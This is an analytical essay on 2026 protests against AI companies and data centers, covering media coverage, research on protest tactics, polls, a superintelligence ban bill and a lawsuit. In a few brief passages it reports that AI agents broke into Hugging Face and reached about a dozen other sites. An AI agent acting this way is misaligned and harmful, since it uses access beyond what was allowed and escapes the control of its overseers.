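That argument works only if the coverage mentioned the concerns. The Post is the only national outlet GeekWire named, and GeekWire quoted one word from it. Someone who read only that activists had embarrassed themselves in a lobby would not have heard about data centers or escaped AI agents. The comment on X is even weaker evidence of public opinion, because GeekWire did not say who wrote it or how many people saw it.

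GeekWire's own article was more informative. One of its nine paragraphs explained the Hugging Face break-in, which many readers would have needed to know about to get the joke, and half a sentence listed the protesters' three concerns. The rest mostly described the scene, the campaign, the organizers and the office.

Five weeks later, the conservative blog Legal Insurrection published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), which grouped the protest with a march in San Francisco and a robot demonstration in Poland and put the word "protests" in quotation marks. Eastman compared the San Francisco marchers' warnings about rogue agents and extinction to earlier "mass hysteria events". Welborn (2026) posted an excerpt of the post on Hot Air, another conservative site, but the excerpt covered only San Francisco.

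That excerpt quotes the Post's report on the San Francisco march, which is a useful comparison because the march had a clear demand. The Post belittled the march, writing that it "drew only a small crowd", but also told readers that the marchers wanted city officials to declare an emergency over AI.

A costumed protest can still get its demand across. On Monday 7 September, about 30 robots marched in circles outside Poland's digital affairs ministry while loudspeakers played slogans such as "Don't wait, regulate", according to AFP's *Robots protest rampant AI in Poland* (2026). AFP also printed a statement from one of the robots. Euronews put the demand for stricter rules in its headline, and Hajdari (2026), in *Robot revolt?*, explained in the opening lines that the organizers were worried about jobs.

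At the March protest outside OpenAI's headquarters, Platformer interviewed a man in a robot costume and referred to him as "the robot", but still reported his arguments in some detail. He had worked in tech and was disturbed by the idea of weapons that could "kill with no conscience, and no human in the loop".

In Warsaw the slogans stated the demand, and in San Francisco a reporter asked the robot what he wanted. No one reported a demand in the Bellevue song, and GeekWire quoted no protester. The organizers could have fixed both problems and kept the vests. "Happy Rogue Day" is only a joke, whereas the title of Transformer's report on the London march in February, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, is also a demand.

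### The case for comic protest

The first argument for comic protest is that it gives editors pictures to publish. A few people holding signs outside an office are rarely news, but people dancing in hot pink vests are more likely to be. GeekWire illustrated its article with the organizers' own images, so the costumes probably helped the protest get covered at all.

A silly costume also reassures guards, employees and passersby that they are not in danger, and balloons would have made the visit less alarming than masks or shouting. This mattered more than usual in Bellevue, where employees had some reason to be nervous about strangers in the lobby. Four months earlier, a man had threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Fortune (2026) suggested that Altman might be suffering for being the industry's most visible face, since OpenAI is almost always the AI company that people outside the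 major tech hubs can name.

Finally, a harsh response to a harmless joke makes the authorities look absurd. Activists call this kind of protest a dilemma action, because the authorities must either let it continue or use force and give the protesters a much better picture than they could have staged themselves.

Protests in Portland, Oregon, followed this pattern in October 2025. President Trump had called the city "war ravaged" and ordered troops there, and people were protesting outside a federal immigration building. An officer sprayed a chemical irritant into the air vent of a protester's inflatable frog costume. Video of this spread widely, and many more people turned up in inflatable costumes.

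The frog costumes also came up in a federal appeals court, where a three-judge panel ruled that month that the deployment could go ahead. Judge Susan Graber dissented, mentioning the protesters' fondness for "chicken suits, inflatable frog costumes, or nothing at all". The majority had accepted the government's description of Portland as a war zone, and Graber wrote that observers might be tempted to see its ruling as "merely absurd". The court later threw out the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case. The costumes had little effect on that decision, because the case depended on the law and on how violent the protests had been, but they made the government's description of the city harder to believe.

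No report of the Bellevue protest mentions guards or police using force, and GeekWire reported no reply from OpenAI. The company avoided the dilemma by not responding publicly, so the protesters had only the attention their own performance could attract.

### The case against it

The main risk is that people laugh at the protesters instead of their target and stop taking the cause seriously. This risk is greater for a protest about rogue AI than for one about immigration raids, because many people still associate AI escaping human control with science fiction, and costumed activists singing about it may confirm that impression. The break-in really happened and had a victim, but a birthday party for the agents makes it sound made up.

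A joke can also convey only so much. Nothing in the photographs from Bellevue showed that the organizers also cared about electricity. Broader coalitions have the same difficulty. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's global organization, told the London marchers, "We do not agree on everything," and listed safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity among their concerns. Fournes then summed these up in two words they could agree on, "slow down".

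Some comic protests are at least partly for the people who take part, but both arguments assume that they are meant to persuade the public. 404 Media reported that protesters dressed as gnomes marched toward Washington Square Park in New York to hold a mock trial of OpenAI and Altman. The trial was part of the "Summer of Ludd", a week of free events that the organizers advertised without social media or a website. Organizers who wanted the largest possible audience would have advertised online. It was also the group's fourth theatrical protest, so the participants presumably enjoyed the earlier ones enough to continue.

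Troublemakers had been holding costume parades and line dances for a year before the Bellevue protest. Whatever the Post thought of the song, it may have helped the organizers by keeping volunteers interested in the duller work of hearings and letters. But there is no record of whether anyone joined or stayed because of it.

### Research on humor

Researchers have mostly studied humor in protest through individual movements. Majken Jul Sørensen's *Humor as a Serious Strategy of Nonviolent Resistance to Oppression* (2008) examined Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Sørensen argued that humor helped Otpor recruit people and build a culture of resistance, and put the government in situations where any reaction looked bad.

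Otpor is a famous success, so it can't show how often comic protests fail. It also faced a government that arrested people for pranks, so joining in took courage and the arrests looked ridiculous. The activists who sang in the Bellevue office lobby risked much less, and OpenAI could wait for them to finish.

Experiments on humor and persuasion address more directly whether the message gets lost. Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007), in *All Joking Aside*, gave students funny messages about social issues. Liking the comedian made the students less inclined to argue with the message, but they also tended to dismiss it as just a joke. This gives both sides of the debate some support. However, the messages were comedy routines that made an argument, which the Bellevue song barely did.

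### Experiments on disruptive protest

The best-known experiments on protest tactics concern actions much more disruptive than a song. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. In total, 3,399 people took part, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site.

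The experiments compared reactions to moderate and "extreme" protests. The researchers defined extreme protests as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, so the results don't depend on one political side.

People supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of its central cause, mostly regardless of their earlier views. Feinberg and colleagues found that observers considered the extreme actions immoral and so felt less emotionally connected to the movement. This led them to identify with it less, which in turn reduced their support.

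Extreme tactics can reduce public support for a movement, but they can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Activists may not see this tradeoff. In an earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, activists were willing to use such tactics because they believed the tactics would win over the public. Kovacheff suggested to the Stanford Social Innovation Review that movements could combine several strategies and try to come across as moral and relatable.

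The Bellevue protest was moderate by the researchers' definition, since no one reported any harm and the only disruption was some noise in a lobby. The experiments therefore give some reason to think it avoided the loss of support that a blockade risks. The students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office until police arrested them took a greater risk, and the headline on Wilkins' article described their sit-in as "storming" the building.

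But the experiments didn't test embarrassment. The last steps in the researchers' explanation could also apply to a protest that people find silly. Someone who cringes at the singers may not want to identify with them, and so may support them less, without thinking they did anything wrong. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens, or that it outweighs the goodwill a cheerful protest might earn.

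James Ozden, who founded the protest research group Social Change Lab, has a broader objection to the experiments. As Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out, everyone in such a study has to look at a protest, whether it is moderate or radical. Outside the laboratory, people never hear about most moderate protests. Ozden thinks the total effect depends on the size of the audience as well as the effect on each person:

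total change in support = number of people who hear of the protest × average change per person

Ozden argues that a less persuasive protest can still be the better choice if it reaches enough people. Suppose a quiet march reaches 20,000 people and wins over one in a hundred, gaining 200 supporters. A stunt that reaches a million people and wins over one in a thousand gains 1,000, even though it is ten times less persuasive per person. This reasoning doesn't apply to a protest that puts people off on average. If the stunt loses one supporter per thousand viewers, a larger audience means more lost supporters.

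GeekWire's claim that the coverage was a win is also untested. The Post gave the protesters a larger audience than they could have found in Bellevue, but nobody measured whether the average reader became more or less sympathetic.

### The radical flank effect

A disruptive protest can also change how people see other groups in the same movement, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Support for a moderate group rose when another group in its movement used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderate group looked less radical by comparison, though its own behavior was the same. A radical agenda without radical tactics did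 not produce the effect.

Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

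A rise of 2.6 points is small, though it would be a good result for a week of protest if it lasted. The survey had no comparison group of people who missed the news, so something else that week may have contributed to the rise. It also measured the response to a campaign that blocked a major road and dominated the news for days, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a protest that most Americans never heard about.

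The Bellevue singers were too mild to serve as a radical flank for other groups. They were more likely to benefit from one, since singing looks harmless compared with chaining a door or occupying a lobby. That benefit is uncertain for AI protests, however. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters questioned PauseAI about a man who had never been a member, which is the opposite of what the experiments would predict. Criminal violence by one person may have different effects from tactics chosen by a group. Neither study tested whether a silly group can make the rest of its movement look silly.

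No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to protests against AI. Advocacy groups do test messages. A letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, complains that organizations survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. But testing wording can't show how people react to protesters in costume.

Researchers could run a simple experiment in which people are randomly assigned to read about the Bellevue song, a plain march with the same demands, or something unrelated, and are then asked what they think of the protest groups and of AI. They would need about 1,600 people for each text to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, meaning a tenth of the usual variation between people's answers. A follow-up a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

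### Polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans agree with the protesters that AI is moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the most recent of these polls, which the Associated Press and the research organization NORC published on 8 October 2026. Fox News surveys of registered voters and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found similar majorities. The highest figure came from a May survey by YouGov (2026).

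| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The concern crosses party lines. In another YouGov poll, from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half gave promoting technological innovation that much importance.

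These polls don't show whether the protest changed anyone's mind. The majority already existed in January, seven months before the protest. The share who said "too fast" was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, a difference well within the usual margin of error.

Even that comparison is unreliable because Pew recorded 16% of people as "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers. Among people who picked an answer in Pew's poll, 75% said "too quickly", though some of the unsure respondents might have chosen "about right" if pressed. It would be as careless to use the 75% figure to argue that concern had fallen by September as to use the others to argue that it had risen.

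Even if a later poll showed a clear rise in the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, the protest would be an unlikely cause. If news of it reached 1% of American adults, or about 2.7 million people, and one in ten of them came to think so, the national figure would rise by 0.1 percentage points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

Many events larger than the protest happened between the spring and autumn polls. OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in and later published the details. Independent researchers then reported that its agents had reached at least a dozen other sites (Nolan, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders noted that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while Trump resisted one. Any of these could have affected opinion and also made people more receptive to protests. People who agree with the protesters may have been persuaded by the same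 news rather than by the protest.

Many people were already worried about the pace of AI, so the organizers had less need to persuade the public than to get those people to act. Opinion polls don't measure whether they did. New members, calls to legislators or turnout at the next protest would be better evidence, but none of the five groups appears to have published such figures for the weeks after the Bellevue protest.

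## Protests and policy from late August to December 2026

At least two of the five Bellevue organizers were protesting again in October, both about data centers. Washington AI Resistance planned events across the state for 4 October, and Troublemakers interrupted a panel in Seattle on 26 October. Other groups kept protesting at AI companies, mostly in small numbers. Opponents of the AI race tried in Congress and in court to stop work on the most advanced models. None of these events has a known connection to the song in Bellevue, apart from shared organizers.

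### The statewide day of action

Washington AI Resistance and its allies planned more than 20 events for Sunday 4 October, according to KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026). Four were in Seattle, and others ranged from Bainbridge Island in the west to Spokane and Walla Walla in the east. The organizers wanted the state to pause construction of new data centers until it had rules on the burdens they place on residents, communities and the environment.

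The organizers provided the number of events, which was based on their plans. Some of the events very likely went ahead, because two weeks later *The AI Wars Come to Ravenna* (Cheadle, 2026) linked to a Seattle Times report on protests in Seattle and across the state that called for a pause. KIRO 7 did not include Bellevue in the nine communities it listed, but those nine probably don't account for all 20 events.

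A statewide pause would do more for the organizers' cause than Seattle's moratorium, which a company can avoid by building outside the city. But it would not cover Oregon's data centers, which draw on the same regional power market.

Support for a pause was probably harder to win in some places than in others. One event was planned for Wenatchee, across the Columbia River from East Wenatchee, where data centers have helped lower property tax rates. Residents there may have more to lose from a pause than people in Seattle.

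### The disruption at Seattle AI Week

Hundreds of people attended Seattle AI Week to discuss the region's future as a center for AI research and business. During the opening panel on Monday 26 October, members of Troublemakers in the audience interrupted several times to object to the push for more data centers.

The demonstrators confronted Beau Perschbacher, a senior policy adviser to Governor Bob Ferguson. Perschbacher was sharing the panel with Mattie Zazueta of OpenAI's global affairs team and had also attended an event with Microsoft leaders. The demonstrators argued that both appearances reflected the influence of large technology companies, according to *At Seattle AI Week, upbeat tech industry outlook is met with protests*, a Seattle Times story reprinted by The Daily Chronicle.

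Bishop reported that Perschbacher, business leaders and Chris Gregoire, governor from 2005 to 2013, argued that the state should do more to keep up with its rivals in AI. The activists interrupted the panel several times, and it presumably resumed each time.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A state can compete for AI companies and their employees without hosting the computers, as OpenAI's Bellevue office shows, so someone could agree with Gregoire about competitiveness and still support a pause on data centers. But a pause could still affect competitiveness, because some AI companies make their money from data centers, and a company choosing where to expand may take a moratorium as a sign that it is unwelcome.

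A seat on a panel is weak evidence for the complaint about influence. Governors' advisers routinely meet with companies, and most members of Ferguson's data center workgroup wanted data centers to cover the full costs they add to the energy system, which a panel controlled by the industry would be unlikely to recommend. The activists had a stronger example in the 2026 legislative session, when, according to Common Dreams, tech lobbyists weakened bills to regulate AI and data centers before most of the bills failed.

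Perschbacher was still a sensible person to confront. Washington's legislature was not due to meet in regular session until 11 January 2027, so a state moratorium could pass that autumn only if the governor or the legislators called a special session. In the meantime, activists could try to influence what the governor would support. OpenAI, the company they had sung to in Bellevue, had no power to grant a moratorium and did not reply publicly.

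The October interruption also got its message across more clearly than the August protest. Todd Bishop covered both for GeekWire. The summary of his August article described the vests, the balloons and the song, but its only mention of the protesters' complaints was a general reference to "AI expansion". The October summary gave the objection to data centers in its first sentence, although the second gave the officials' argument. This is only one reporter's coverage, and it doesn't show which protest readers liked better. People who came to hear a panel may well have resented the interruptions.

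A similar protest in New York went further on Wednesday 23 September, when the activist group Climate Defiance disrupted a panel on AI and climate during Climate Week. The group boasted online that it had "halted Amazon's panel" and that every guest and speaker had to leave. Frederick (2026) pointed out in *Designed to Withstand* that the software company Okta, not Amazon, had organized the panel, though Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division also took part. The mistake gave critics an easy way to dismiss a protest that had otherwise achieved its aim.

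### Protests at AI companies and conferences

In the first days of September, OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a G20 event in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Technology executives there promoted AI and called for more data centers while protesters gathered outside. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, took the protest as a sign of the industry's "growing popularity problem", though the polls are much better evidence of that problem than any one protest.

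On Thursday 17 September, activists held a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco on the last day of Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, which drew more than 40,000 people. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) put the crowd at the rally at about two dozen. The New York Post wrote that "a few dozen" people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's office and then to City Hall, where they asked officials to declare an emergency over AI.

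The conservative blog Legal Insurrection called this march "manufactured". The Post report it quoted describes the Thursday march, but the blog dated it to a Friday, which makes it look like a separate protest in late September. The "marching robots" in the blog's headline were in Poland.

In the excerpt Welborn posted, the evidence for the charge is the marchers' "carefully curated message" and custom T-shirts. Neither suggests that anyone paid them or that they were insincere. Volunteers can order two dozen printed shirts for a few hundred dollars, and activists of every kind plan their slogans. A rich donor trying to fake a mass movement would also presumably have wanted more than a few dozen people.

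The next national protest was "Freeze AI Now" on Tuesday 20 October. A nonprofit called Irreplaceable organized walkouts and rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, including in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. The protesters wanted AI development to pause so that the public and Congress could set limits on the technology. About two dozen people attended the rally at OpenAI in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). If that turnout was typical, about 1,200 people took part nationwide, roughly as many as the "Dump Big Tech" participants claimed for their campaign. This estimate is weak because it relies on a single rally, and those on large campuses could have been much bigger.

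Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national labor unions. The group started in August, the same month as "Dump Big Tech", but the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other. Founders with such different backgrounds probably needed more than a couple of weeks to agree on a new organization.

The San Francisco rally brought together concerns that earlier protests had mostly kept apart. One sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers" and another "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". The speakers included Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, whose earlier marches had asked companies for a conditional pause. David Krueger had hoped in March for a broad coalition against AI, and by October organizers from its different parts were speaking at the same rally.

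The September and October protests drew much smaller crowds than the July march, when hundreds walked past the same companies, even though the public had since learned far more about the Hugging Face break-in. This may be because the July march was on a Saturday and the later protests were on working days, rather than because interest had faded. The Tuesday protest in March over OpenAI's Pentagon deal had drawn only about fifty people, despite heavy news coverage of the deal.

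### Seattle's rules for data centers

Seattle had taken its main steps on data centers before the Bellevue protest. The city council passed its moratorium in June and approved higher electricity rates for new data centers in July. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026) reported that council members were worried about electricity costs, pollution and noise, none of which has to do with AI escaping human control.

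The five proposed data centers would have used about a third of Seattle's electricity, according to 350 Seattle. At that scale, the higher rates may matter more than the moratorium in the long run. The moratorium lasts one year, though the council can extend it six months at a time. The higher rates start when it ends, so they would apply from about June 2027 or, after one extension, from about December 2027.

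The moratorium came with a work plan for the city to develop permanent rules, including some on utility rates. 350 Seattle treats the year as a deadline for influencing them, since weak rules could undo much of what the activists won in June.

Some of the Bellevue organizers can claim some credit for the moratorium. In June, two months before the Bellevue protest, Waging Nonviolence (2026) attributed the moratorium to months of work by local activists, including Troublemakers and 350 Seattle.

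### Data centers in the midterm elections

By October, AI was an issue even in a state legislative race in North Seattle. Cheadle reported on 19 October that large amounts of out-of-state money were going into a normally quiet district. The winner would be able to vote on any statewide moratorium, so the race was more directly connected to the activists' demand than most congressional races were.

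Cheadle thought 2026 would probably be remembered as the year AI became a mainstream political issue. The article mentioned protests against data centers, cyberattacks by AI agents, and Jacob Coxon, who became famous overnight after quitting Anthropic and warning the public. These gave voters many reasons to think about AI besides the lobby protest.

Economic worries probably helped too. Andy Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, told Axios in July that there would be a "real populist backlash" if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI. Tom Brookes of Milltown Partners said AI was arriving when Americans "already feel angry, insecure and pessimistic". If they are right, politicians would have faced pressure over AI even without an organized campaign against data centers.

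In mid-October, *Protest gegen Rechenzentren in den USA* (Mai, 2026), a report for the German newspaper taz, described protests against data centers as growing and as an important campaign topic. Like Cheadle's article, it appeared before the 3 November vote, so it shows that candidates were talking about data centers but not that the issue decided any race.

Election results would be hard to interpret. In Ohio, both main candidates for governor had proposed some kind of halt to construction, so either one's victory would be weak evidence of what voters thought of the idea. New York voters had a clearer choice between Governor Kathy Hochul's pause and Bruce Blakeman's preference for local deals, but they were also voting on other issues.

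### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on the protesters' other main concern, control of AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

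A law could halt all the American companies at once, unlike the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race asked companies to make. But a law would not bind developers in China, and the American companies would almost certainly object on those grounds.

Defining "precursor" traits is also difficult. Too narrow a definition lets companies keep building dangerous systems that fall just outside it, while one that is too broad covers products people already use. The libertarian magazine Reason made the second complaint in the title of its November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

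The bill had not become law by early December and will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown, could also veto it. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

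The August protests probably did not prompt the bill. Sanders had endorsed a national halt to data center construction in December 2025, and the Hugging Face break-in gave members of Congress a much stronger reason to act than the protesters' song about it.

### The lawsuit against frontier AI companies

On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By suing OpenAI's rivals too, they avoided the weakness of the ChatGPT boycott, which mostly moved customers to other AI companies.

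The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as science fiction. They also help show that the companies knew about the risk when they decided to continue.

Winning the case will be much harder. California courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice, but a private plaintiff generally has to show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice. A future catastrophe doesn't meet that test, however likely. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry, and many judges would rather leave that decision to Congress.
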